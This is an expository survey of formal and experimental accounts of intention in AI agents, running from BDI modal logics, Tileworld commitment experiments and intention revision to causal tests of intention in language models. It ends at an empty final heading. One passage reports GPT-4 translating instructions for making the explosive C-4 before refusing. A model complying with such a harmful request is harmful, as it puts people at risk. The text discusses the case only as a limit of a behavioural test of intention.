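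This solution depends on the patient changing her mind about the pain. According to Creel's summary of the logic, even if she never does, she can still have a persistent goal of getting the filling without a persistent goal of feeling the pain. Rao and Georgeff say that the problem remains in all non-trivial cases. The definitions partly support both views. If the dentist retires and she comes to think the filling impossible, she will drop the pain from her goals too, although she could still be hurt in other ways, so the pain was not a persistent goal. But if the appointment goes ahead, she keeps the pain among her goals until she feels it, which is all that persistence requires. Whether she is committed to being hurt therefore depends on an event outside her mind, the dentist's retirement.

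Rao and Georgeff's solution is to change which worlds are related. Every belief tree must contain a goal tree, but there may be additional goal and intention trees that no belief tree contains. The patient might have two intention trees:

| Intention tree | Filling | Pain | Does a belief tree contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |

She intends the filling because it happens in both trees, but not the pain, which happens in only one, however certain she is that it will occur. She can still use her belief about the pain in planning, for instance by taking a painkiller with her.

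The drawback is that she believes the future in tree 2 is impossible. Rao and Georgeff describe intention trees as worlds the agent has committed herself to trying to bring about, and it is hard to see how she could try to bring about that one. The logic permits such trees but does not determine when an agent has them, so a designer must decide which consequences are side effects and add trees for them. The method also does not help with logical consequences, which hold in every tree. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their agents intend every logical truth, and that an agent who intends both p and "if p then q" also intends q.

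### Giving up closure

A more drastic remedy is to replace the definition of intention as truth in all of a set of worlds with a neighbourhood semantics. The agent's state then contains a collection of propositions, each a set of worlds, and she has an attitude to p only if the set for p is in the collection. She can therefore intend the filling without intending the pain. Meyer and colleagues report that Su and others revised Cohen and Levesque's logic this way while keeping the rule that agents do not prefer what they believe to be false. However, an agent who prefers "p and q" no longer has to prefer p.

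This may not be a problem for preferences, since a hiker can want a tent and its poles together without wanting the tent alone. But an intention to carry both is also an intention to carry the tent, and a robot with that intention has to act on each part of it.

Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack proposed a related approach in the early 1990s. They represented intentions explicitly as items in the agent's state, along with the relations between them, such as one intention being a means to another. This representation is closer to the patient's actual reasoning, since the pain serves no purpose in her plan, and it is more like a program's list of tasks. But if Nora intends to buy bread and intends to post a letter, the list may not include "buy bread and post a letter". The designer must add rules for combining intentions and checking that they are consistent, which earlier logics supplied automatically.

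Other researchers restrict intentions to propositions the agent is aware of, as theorists have done with explicit belief. Khaitovich and Özgün object that this does not explain the dentist case, because the patient is aware of the pain. Restricting intentions to propositions she can conceive fails for the same reason.

### Intending one of two equivalent things

Collections of sets of worlds still cannot distinguish propositions that are true in exactly the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün argue that a person can intend one such proposition without intending the other. In one example, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50 per cent chance of losing them with it. If he agrees to the treatment, he intends to have a 50 per cent chance of keeping his teeth, but not a 50 per cent chance of losing them. In another example, a citizen pays her taxes knowing that the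 monarch always spends them on ceremonies. She intends to pay, but does not intend her money to be spent on ceremonies.

The tax example is less convincing, since Rao and Georgeff could add a tree where the monarch spends the money on roads. They cannot add such a tree for the teeth example, because a 50 per cent chance of keeping the teeth is the same thing as a 50 per cent chance of losing them. Someone could reply that the patient has a single intention, to reduce his risk, which can be described in two ways. A theory that separates equivalent propositions has to treat the two descriptions as different intentions.

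Khaitovich and Özgün build on a proposal by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein that an intention is an answer to the question of what to do. Beddor and Goldstein represent this question, the agent's decision problem, by dividing the possible worlds into groups, each of which is a complete answer. Someone going to the railway station might consider taking the bus, taking the tram or walking. She can intend to take the bus, which is one group, or to take either the bus or the tram, which combines two. She cannot intend anything that is true in some worlds of a group and false in others.

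Suppose the dental patient's groups are "filling" and "no filling". If an untreated tooth sometimes hurts, pain occurs in every world of the first group but only some of the second, so on this account she does not intend it. But if an untreated tooth never hurts, and nothing else would hurt her, pain occurs in exactly the worlds where she has the filling, so she does intend it. This is wrong, because what she intends should not depend on whether untreated teeth hurt.

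To avoid this, Khaitovich and Özgün treat decision problems as basic objects instead of groups of worlds. Let R(w) be the worlds where the agent's intention in w is satisfied, let f(w) be the problem she is trying to solve in w, and let s(α) be the set of problems to which bringing about α is at least a partial solution. Then:

"The agent intends α" is true in w if and only if α is true in every world in R(w) and f(w) is in s(α).

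A designer can now put the patient's problem in s(filling) and leave it out of s(pain), even if the filling and the pain occur in exactly the same worlds. A logic that distinguishes equivalent propositions in this way is called hyperintensional.

This logic keeps several rules that a neighbourhood semantics lacks. Intentions are consistent, and an agent intends "p and q" exactly when she intends p and intends q. Closure holds in a limited form, in which an agent who intends p also intends any necessary consequence of p that is a partial solution to her problem. A clerk asked for a ticket for a particular train can therefore intend to hand over that ticket without intending to hand over a ticket for platform 2, even though he knows the train leaves from there.

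The logic still has some odd results. If the patient intends to have the filling, she also intends the trivial proposition that she will either have it or not, because the logic assigns a statement and its negation to the same problems. Or suppose Nora is deciding what to do with a letter, and posting it and burning it are both relevant to that problem. If she intends to post it, she also intends to post it or burn it.

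It is harder to say what counts as a partial solution. Khaitovich and Özgün appeal to control, arguing that the citizen controls whether she pays but cannot stop the monarch from spending the money on ceremonies. Yet she could stop it by not paying, just as the dental patient could avoid the pain by not having the filling. If the patient is choosing between a painful filling that lasts and a painless one that does not, she may think about little except the pain. Including pain in her decision problem would make the logic imply that she intends it. Leaving it out gives the right answer, but only because the designer already knew that the pain was a side effect. Khaitovich and Özgün leave a formal definition of control to future work.

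Their logic also has no operators for belief or time, so it cannot express how long an agent must keep an intention. Unlike Rao and Georgeff's logic, it does not allow intentions about intentions, so it cannot describe someone who intends to intend to drink the toxin, hoping for the billionaire's million dollars.

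## Keeping and revising intentions

A designer has to decide when an agent should reconsider its intentions, and which of them should change when it does. For example, Nora sets off for the shop at five, and on the way she passes a café, meets a friend and feels a drop of rain. If she replanned her evening each time, the shop would shut before she got there, but if she never reconsidered, she would keep walking even after hearing that the shop had burned down.

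### A filter with an override

Weighing options takes time, and the world may change before the agent has finished. Bratman and colleagues designed an agent that uses its existing plans to limit the options it weighs. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete plans that the agent has adopted only in outline. If the agent intends to read a book, for example, the options might be to get it from a library or a bookshop. An opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the agent's surroundings. A compatibility filter then blocks any option that conflicts with the agent's plans, and the agent deliberates about the rest.

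The filter saves effort only if running it takes much less computation than deliberation. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time or place. A filter this simple makes mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call it "leaky" if it lets incompatible options through and "clogged" if it blocks compatible ones. What it blocks also depends on how much the agent has already decided. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book by some unspecified means, because a credit card would do.

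Some blocked options are still worth considering, so the design includes a filter override, a list of conditions under which the agent weighs a blocked option against the intention it conflicts with. The agent is cautious when a blocked option triggers the override and bold when it doesn't. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a robot sent to repair a video display. Rosie assumes the picture tube has burned out and brings a new one.

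| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | What it does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | Turns the contrast up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | Repairs the tube | No, deliberating costs more than it gains |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Replaces it as planned | No, deliberating changes nothing |
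| There is a spare tube, worse than Rosie's | No | Uses its own tube | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them is easy | No | Uses its own tube | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would delay important work | No | Uses its own tube | Yes |

Rosie uses the inferior tube in the last two cases. In the last one, however, comparing the tubes and switching would not have been worthwhile, so Bratman and colleagues do not count this as a fault in the design.

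No override can avoid every bad case. One that triggered deliberation only when it would lead to a worthwhile change would already have identified the better option, so the agent would have no need to deliberate. A designer must therefore trade wasted deliberation against missed opportunities. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, although this will sometimes waste time. If the available tubes are nearly identical, Rosie should ignore the alternatives and accept that it will occasionally miss a better one. Both rules depend on something Rosie can check quickly, such as the price of a tube. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override if it notices too much fruitless deliberation or too many missed opportunities.

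### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

In their logic of 1991, Rao and Georgeff describe three rules for giving up an intention that p will inevitably come about:

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | She believes p is true | BEL(p) |
| Single-minded | She believes p is true, or no longer believes p is possible | BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional(eventually p)) |
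| Open-minded | She believes p is true, or no longer has p as a goal | BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional(eventually p)) |

Suppose Nora intends to get bread, then hears that the only shop selling it has burned down. If she is single-minded, she drops the intention. If she is blindly committed, she must keep it. But under strong realism, she cannot have a goal or an intention that she believes is impossible, so she would have to refuse to believe the news. An open-minded Nora would also drop the intention after the fire, but even without the fire she may drop it because she decides she would rather have rice.

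Single-minded commitment is close to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal and can make an agent just as stubborn. A single-minded Rosie would replace the tube even after finding the contrast was off. Open-minded commitment allows Rosie to stop, but only if its goals change, and the rule does not specify when they should. The override, rather than any of the three rules, determines how often an agent should check its beliefs and goals.

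### Experiments in Tileworld

How often an agent should check depends on how fast its surroundings change and how long it takes to think. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) tests a version of the filter in a simulated world where an agent on a grid earns points by pushing tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. The experimenter can set how often objects appear and disappear, and how much the holes vary in difficulty and reward. A hole may vanish while the agent is planning how to fill it or pushing a tile towards it.

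Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version of this world. They varied how fast the world changed, how long an agent took to make a plan, and how much of a plan it carried out before reconsidering. Their boldest agents finished each plan before making another, while their most cautious reconsidered at every step. They measured effectiveness as an agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

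How often an agent should replan depends partly on how long planning takes. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent, which plans once, arrives after 12 units. A cautious agent, which makes a new plan before every step, needs 10 × (2 + 1) = 30. If the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent reaches it in time. If planning takes no time, both arrive after ten units, and the cautious agent will also notice if a better hole appears on the way.

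Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly and planning took a long time. When the world changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed when a target had disappeared or a better one had appeared.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack describes a weakness of the original Tileworld, which gave the agent little to deliberate about. The agent had only one kind of goal, and a hole was worth the same however the agent filled it. The later version gave tiles and holes shapes, with extra points for matching them. It also required the agent to refuel, let it carry several tiles at once, though this burned more fuel, and added the goal of building stockpiles of tiles.

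In this richer world, Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change. Each of the 154 combinations had 51 trials, and each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one square. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing a plan, while the least committed always stopped to assess any change it noticed. The most committed agent had the higher average effectiveness at every rate of change, but its advantage depended on the rate:

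| Rate of change | t statistic for the difference | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.12 | p < 0.15 |
| 5 | 3.15 | p < 0.0025 |
| 20 | 7.00 | p < 0.0005 |
| 40 | 3.16 | p < 0.0005 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.71 | p < 0.25 |

The t statistic compares the difference in average scores with the variation between trials, so it measures how reliable the difference is, not how large. Pollack describes the differences as "not enormous". In the slowest world, the agent usually had time to deal with new options, so it gained little by ignoring them. Scores there also varied widely, because the agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything. At speeds in between, a faster world favoured commitment because deliberation took longer relative to the pace of change. But each missed opportunity also mattered more, which counted against commitment,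 because the agent could complete only a small share of the tasks.

In experiments with fast worlds, Kinny and Georgeff found an advantage for caution, but Pollack did not. Pollack notes that Kinny and Georgeff used a modified notion of filtering. Her agents used the original one, in which an important enough option can trigger an override, and this may have protected the committed agents from some of the disadvantages of boldness.

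Pollack acknowledges that Tileworld sacrifices realism for control. In Tileworld, the designer knows the value of every success, and a failure only loses points. She expects the same two effects to compete in other environments, though the most helpful level of commitment will differ. The experiments are good evidence that the best level of commitment depends on the environment, but they don't show how often a hospital robot should reconsider.

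### Intentions as entries in a database

When an agent learns something new or accepts a new task, it may have to change several beliefs and intentions to make them consistent again. In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed treating this as a problem of database management. In his account, a planner decides what to do and when, and a database stores the resulting intentions alongside the agent's beliefs and keeps the two consistent. Shoham, Thomas Icard and Eric Pacuit developed this into a formal theory of revision in 2010. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020), which Icard and Pacuit wrote with van Zee, Doder and colleagues, presents another version.

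Van Zee and colleagues use a household robot called Bobby to show why the timing of intentions matters. Bobby's first software makes it abandon each errand when someone gives it another. The second makes it leave everything until the last moment, so when an open bridge delays it, it reaches the shop after closing time. The third gives it a schedule it cannot rearrange. Bobby starts a three-hour clean at noon, misses the shopping it had planned for two o'clock, and never makes dinner. In their theory, each intention is therefore an action paired with a time, such as (buy food, 0).

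An agent needs to base some of its beliefs on its own intentions. If Bobby intends to buy food, it can plan to cook on the assumption that there will be food in the house. But if it stored this assumption like any other belief, it might drop the intention, keep the belief, and plan to cook with food that nobody was going to buy. Van Zee and colleagues avoid this by separating two kinds of belief. Strong beliefs do not depend on what the agent will do. They include beliefs about which actions are possible and what would result from them. Weak beliefs are whatever follows from the strong beliefs together with the agent's intentions:

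WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I})

SB is the set of strong beliefs, I is the set of intentions, do(a)ₜ means that the agent does action a at time t, and Cn gives everything that follows. If (buy food, 0) is removed from I, the agent also loses the belief that there will be food at time 1, unless that belief follows from something else. Similarly, a reason maintenance system withdraws a conclusion that has lost its support.

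In the theory, an agent believes that the results of its intended actions will come about, but it need not believe that the preconditions will hold, as long as it doesn't believe that they won't. Bobby can therefore intend to cook for guests without knowing whether they are coming, and should drop the intention if it learns that they are not.

A database is coherent if the strong beliefs are consistent with carrying out all the intended actions, with their preconditions satisfied, for some choice of actions at the times in between. The preconditions must be checked together because Bobby, for example, may have enough money to buy either food or cleaning equipment, but not both.

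Coherence is a weak requirement because it shows only that there is some way to carry out the intentions. In an example from van Zee and colleagues, Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, but can afford only one of them. Bobby could rob a bank at time 1, and that is enough to make the intentions coherent. If there is no other way to get the money, the database may imply that Bobby *will* rob the bank. The designer therefore needs something else to exclude ways that nobody would accept.

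### A belief that forces an intention out

The rules for revising this database extend a theory of belief revision published in 1985 by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and known as AGM after their initials. In that theory, a reasoner accepts the new information, keeps all her old beliefs if they fit with it, and ends up with consistent beliefs as long as the information is itself consistent. Van Zee and colleagues revise the strong beliefs in this way first, without considering the intentions. This prevents wishful thinking, because the agent's intention to do something never counts as evidence that it can. The agent then revises its intentions according to five postulates:

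1. The resulting database is coherent.
2. A new intention goes in if it is coherent with the beliefs on its own, even if every old intention has to go.
3. If the new intention is coherent with all the old ones, they all stay.
4. Nothing enters except the new intention.
5. The agent drops no more than it has to, so putting back any of the dropped intentions would make the database incoherent.

Suppose Bobby believes it has £30. Food costs £20 and cleaning equipment costs £10, and there is no food in the house and no way to get more money. Bobby intends to buy food at time 0, buy equipment at time 1, and cook at time 2. It then learns that it has only £20. Its new strong beliefs rule out buying both things, so the three intentions are no longer coherent, and Bobby must drop at least one of them.

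| Intentions kept | Coherent? | Allowed by the postulates? |
|---|---|---|
| Food, equipment, cooking | No, Bobby cannot afford both purchases | No |
| Equipment, cooking | No, there would be nothing to cook | No |
| Food, cooking | Yes | Yes |
| Equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Food | Yes | No, Bobby could also keep cooking |

Bobby can keep its intentions about the food and the cooking and drop the one about the equipment, or it can keep only the one about the equipment. The first option also removes its weak belief that there will be new equipment in the house. The fifth postulate rules out dropping an intention that Bobby could simply have kept, but the postulates do not favour the first option merely because it preserves more intentions.

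Van Zee and colleagues' main result is a representation theorem. It shows that every method of revision that follows the rules works as if the agent had a ranking of possible situations by plausibility and a selection function for intentions. The situations compatible with the agent's present beliefs are at the top of the ranking. After learning something, the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible situations where the new information holds. If Bobby had learned only that it had less than £30, and had ranked £20 as the next most plausible amount, it would now believe it had £20. The selection function then uses these new beliefs to pick which of the permitted sets of intentions to keep.

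Conversely, any suitable ranking and selection function together produce a method that satisfies the postulates. The theorem applies only up to a chosen date, because its proof requires a single formula that expresses all the agent's strong beliefs, and beliefs about an endless future might not be expressible in one. It also lets the selection function choose between dinner and cleaning equipment in any way the postulates permit.

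### Choosing the best revised intentions

Adding values and costs can settle such choices. *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) defines the benefit of a set of intentions as the value of the desires it would satisfy minus the cost of its actions. It calls an agent weakly rational if the agent's beliefs are consistent, its goals are consistent, it believes it can carry out each intended action, and it does not intend to bring about anything it already believes is true. A fully rational agent also has a set of intentions with the highest benefit available. If several sets tie, it chooses one that keeps as many of its old intentions as possible, and if some still tie, one with the fewest intentions overall.

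In the main example, a man in Paris wants to visit a colleague in London, have a good meal, and avoid going hungry. He plans to take a taxi to the airport, which is expensive but gets him there early enough to eat well. Then the colleague rings and promises to take him to a fine restaurant in London.

| Plan | Benefit before the call | Benefit after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, airport meal, flight | 1,100 − 590 = 510 | 1,100 − 590 = 510 |
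| Bus, takeaway food, flight | 1,035 − 540 = 495 | 1,100 − 540 = 560 |
| Bus, flight | 1,000 − 520 = 480 | 1,060 − 520 = 540 |

Because of the new belief, he must drop the taxi and the airport meal, although both are still possible and his desires have not changed. Under van Zee and colleagues' postulates, he could have kept them. Eating at home before taking the bus also has a benefit of 560. This plan and the takeaway plan each keep only the flight from his original intentions, so the rule for ties does not decide between them.

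This theory gives intentions very little stability. If the new plan had been better by even a single unit, the man would have had to switch, because his old intentions count only in a tie. The benefit also leaves out the effort of working out what to do, and that effort made some of Rosie's deliberation a mistake. The effort can be large. Grant and colleagues prove that deciding whether a better set of intentions exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

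They also allow an instruction to change what an agent believes. The man's wife asks him to buy their son a present at the airport, though he had not believed he could buy one there. Under one of their rules, he adopts the intention and comes to believe he can carry it out. If he had thought he already had a present, he would give up that belief too, trusting that his wife knew better. Van Zee and colleagues have a rule that intentions must not influence strong beliefs, which appears to conflict with this. But their theory can handle the example if the man, who is treating his wife's request as evidence, revises his beliefs before adding the intention.

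For simplicity, Grant and colleagues leave out time and assume that no intended action affects the preconditions of another. In *GROVE*, Leask argues that earlier theories of rational revision do not adequately address whether an agent can carry out all its intentions together, or how it should handle subgoals and failed plans. GROVE models agents that, like the bread-fetching robot, select plans from a library. Such an agent works out the sequences of steps that would achieve each goal, combines them into possible schedules for all its goals, discards the schedules it cannot execute, ranks the rest by preference, and commits to the most preferred one. Leask proves that this agent is weakly rational in Grant and colleagues' sense.

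Leask's example is a rover collecting rocks on Mars. When it notices an interesting new rock, it has to consider whether it can reach the rock, whether it has room to carry it, and whether to leave another rock behind. If the rock turns out to be the tip of a huge boulder, the rover should drop its intention to collect it. If the rover's wheels later slip and one of its samples falls into the collection bin by accident, it should drop its intention to put that sample in the bin, because the sample is already there. A single-minded agent would also drop both intentions. But GROVE can also require the rover to abandon a rock it could still collect, even after making progress towards it, if an incompatible alternative leads to a better schedule overall.

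Comparing every schedule is often impractical. Two plans of ten steps each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, and three such plans in more than five trillion. Leask therefore describes a bounded version of GROVE that examines only a sample of schedules, and gives conditions under which it still commits to a rational one. Random sampling can work well if a good schedule is enough. With 59 independent random draws, the chance of finding at least one schedule from the best 5 per cent is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 per cent. This is less reassuring if only a handful of schedules avoid a disaster, because a schedule in the best 5 per cent could still lose the rover.

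## Finding intentions and preferences in existing systems

A robot's designer can store its intentions explicitly, for example as a stack of tasks. Nobody designs such a store into a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). People still say that these models want to help, prefer some outcomes or plan ahead. Philosophers disagree about what would justify these descriptions, and the disagreement affects which experiments count as evidence.

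### Prediction or internal structure

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if what he called the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. Taking this stance means treating the system as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can predict that it will save its queen without knowing anything about its code. Dennett thought there was no further fact to discover about whether such a system has beliefs and desires. A thermostat barely qualifies, since a description of its mechanism predicts its behaviour just as well.

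Critics reply that a system's internal structure matters too. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the next one. An observer taking the intentional stance would predict its replies very well, but no part of the machine functions as a belief or an intention. On this view, ascribing a belief or an intention to a system is correct only if the system contains a state with the right causal role. Doyle's definitions of the attitudes by their roles also favor this view.

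Under Dennett's view, an experimenter needs predictions that succeed in many kinds of situation, because a rule that predicts answers to one questionnaire may predict nothing else. The structural view requires the experimenter to find a state inside the system, change it, and show that behaviour changes as the theory implies.

### Intention as the reason for an act

Causal definitions make intention testable by defining it in terms of what an agent would do if some outcome no longer depended on its choice. They express this in a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on others.

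The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the psychologist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed such a definition in 2018. An agent intends to influence a variable if some alternative act would be at least as good as the chosen one when that variable, possibly along with others, is fixed at the value the chosen act produces. The fixed set must include only variables needed to meet this condition. To intend to bring about a particular value, the agent must intend to influence the variable, the value must be possible given the act, and no other possible value may be better for the agent.

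Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object to the last requirement. Their example is a program that recommends videos and gains utility when its user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program the most utility, though the program cannot cause this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition then implies that the program intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user falls asleep. It should instead imply that the program intends this only in the cases where the user stays awake, because the program chooses videos for the cases where its choice makes a difference.

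The definition that Ward and colleagues put in its place is, in outline, that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it under some other act would make that act just as good. For the full version, let a setting be one way that everything outside the agent's control could turn out. The agent follows policy π and could have followed π̂. It intends the outcomes Y in the settings W if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y fixed in W at the values it has under π)

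and no smaller choice of Y or W would do. When the user is asleep, the video plays whatever the program recommends. Fixing that outcome changes nothing, so the requirement that W be as small as possible leaves those settings out.

The set Y can contain several outcomes because people often act for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. Keeping her money would be worth only 4 if she were guaranteed one of the benefits anyway, but 8 if she were guaranteed any two. Each benefit belongs to a pair that would remove her reason to give, so she intends all three. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but guaranteeing her a place on the list would never change whether she gives, so she does not intend that outcome.

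### The terror bomber and the strategic bomber

Philosophers often test accounts of intention with an example of two pilots. The terror bomber bombs a school because the children's deaths will frighten the enemy into surrender. The strategic bomber bombs a munitions factory to win the war, knowing that the blast will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the same number of deaths, but only the terror bomber's plan depends on them.

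Suppose that for each pilot victory is worth 10, the deaths cost 2 and flying the mission costs 1.

| | Terror bomber | Strategic bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the bombs | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 | 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at home, but the children die anyway | 10 − 2 = 8 | −2 |
| Stay at home, but the factory blows up anyway | 0 | 10 |

If the children were going to die anyway, the terror bomber would rather stay at home, so he intends their deaths. The strategic bomber would still fly, because the factory would still be standing. So he intends to destroy the factory but not to kill the children, even though he is certain they will die and minds their deaths no more than the terror bomber does.

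The modal logics had trouble with side effects that an agent is certain of. The causal definition avoids this by considering a case, which the pilot knows will not happen, in which the deaths do not depend on the explosion. It also handles the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's objection that the terror bomber only needs the children to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. In the causal model, the deaths produce that appearance and the appearance produces the surrender. Guaranteeing the deaths would still make the mission pointless, so the definition counts them as an intended means.

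Whether an outcome counts as intended depends on the variables the theorist chooses. If a single variable stood for "factory and school destroyed", the strategic bomber would count as intending to destroy both. No intervention can separate a 50 per cent chance of keeping one's teeth from a 50 per cent chance of losing them, so the definition does not help with that case. It also covers only the intention with which someone acts. Ward and colleagues set aside intentions for the future, and their models contain a single decision, so the agent has no later chance to reconsider.

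### Measuring intention with probabilities

After an accident, investigators may want to judge whether, and to what degree, an autonomous system caused harm intentionally. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes two measures for this, agency and the intention quotient. Both apply to Markov decision processes, which describe a situation by its possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another.

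The measures compare three probabilities of the event under investigation. P_max is the highest probability that any policy could give it, P_min is the lowest, and P_π is its probability under the policy that the system actually followed:

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a pedestrian. The best braking would leave a 0.05 chance of hitting her, and driving straight at her would give a 0.85 chance. The car's own policy gives 0.25. Its agency is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.8, so it had considerable control over the outcome. Its intention quotient is (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.8 = 0.25, so it drove much more like a car avoiding her than like one trying to hit her. On an icy road, where every policy gives a chance between 0.60 and 0.62, the quotient would be close to meaningless, and an investigator would do better to look at how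 the car behaves in similar situations where it has more control.

To use these measures, an investigator must know the transition probabilities, the available actions, and what the policy would have done in situations that never arose, but she doesn't need to know the system's utilities. She must also choose the event in advance. If the car misjudged the road, she has to decide whether to use the true probabilities or the ones the car used.

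The intention quotient does not distinguish between the two bombers. If the children die when the bombs fall and live otherwise, both pilots have an agency of 1 and an intention quotient of 1. A high quotient shows that the agent behaved as if it were aiming at the event, which the strategic bomber also did. The measure is better for ruling intention out, since an agent that had plenty of control and kept the event's probability near its minimum was presumably not aiming at it.

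### Testing trained systems for intentions

A language model's utilities are unknown, and so is its causal model of the world, if it has one. For such cases, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural definition: a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. They prove that this agrees with the original definition if the system chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and departs from its alternative policy only when it benefits from doing so.

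Experimenters applied the test to two programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to a coin. One had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. The other had trained with coins in many places. It stopped heading for the end of the level once the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. An observer could not have told the two programs apart during ordinary play on the original levels.

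Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user mentioned a banana at the start, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. In another conversation, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help. Once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin.

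The test can mislead. In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". By the behavioural definition, this change means it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made avoiding harm weigh more heavily than being helpful. In a conversation, the only way to guarantee an outcome is to say that it has happened, which also gives the model new information. The ambulance case has the same weakness, since the safest medical advice depends on whether help is coming.

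These are single conversations chosen as demonstrations, so they don't show how often the behaviour occurs. They support the idea that a model can act for the sake of an outcome, including one that is only a means to another. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the conversation towards "monkey" first. The conversations do not show whether the model would keep to an aim that became inconvenient.

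### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Preferences are easier to measure in bulk. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put most questions ten times in each order and fitted a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ² to every outcome. The probability of choosing x over y is then

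P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If the means are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas coin tosses would produce cycles in a quarter of them. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its prizes as models grew. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

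This is good evidence for transitivity and fairly good evidence for expected utility, but much weaker evidence for completeness. Some models answered "A" regardless of the options' order. GPT-4o did so when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted "always A" as indifference and recorded a tie. But an agent that couldn't rank the car against $3,000 would also take the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Distinguishing indifference from a gap in the agent's preferences requires the improvement test with a small sum, such as raising the offer to $3,001.

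Fitting a utility function may also be easier than it sounds. A language model that must answer with one token scores each possible answer and picks each with a probability that depends on its score. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that this is exactly a standard economic model of choice, with the scores as utilities. Some utilities therefore always fit the choices from any single menu of options, much as the representation theorems let a theorist describe an agent as maximising utility whatever goes on inside it. The test is whether the same utilities predict choices from new menus. The study fitted risk preferences to many models and found them all risk-averse, but it did not settle whether this holds when a model reasons before answering.

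Context can strongly affect a language model's choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to pick a premium product when the prompt hinted at pleasure as when it hinted at practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat raised the rate by 248 per cent compared with calling it a normal one, while paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account raised it by 36 per cent. A decision theorist can keep the preference ordering consistent by counting a premium product bought as a treat as a different outcome from the same product bought routinely, but then preferences measured in one context no longer predict choices in another.

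Models also have trouble keeping to one utility function when they describe someone else's preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares a model's estimates of what items are worth to a person with its judgements about which offers that person would take. If a kettle is worth $40 to Nora and a toaster $35, she should prefer the toaster at $20 to the kettle at $30, because she gains $15 instead of $10. The models' two sets of answers were inconsistent with each other, which is a problem for anyone who lets a model shop for them.

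### Whether the preferences do any work

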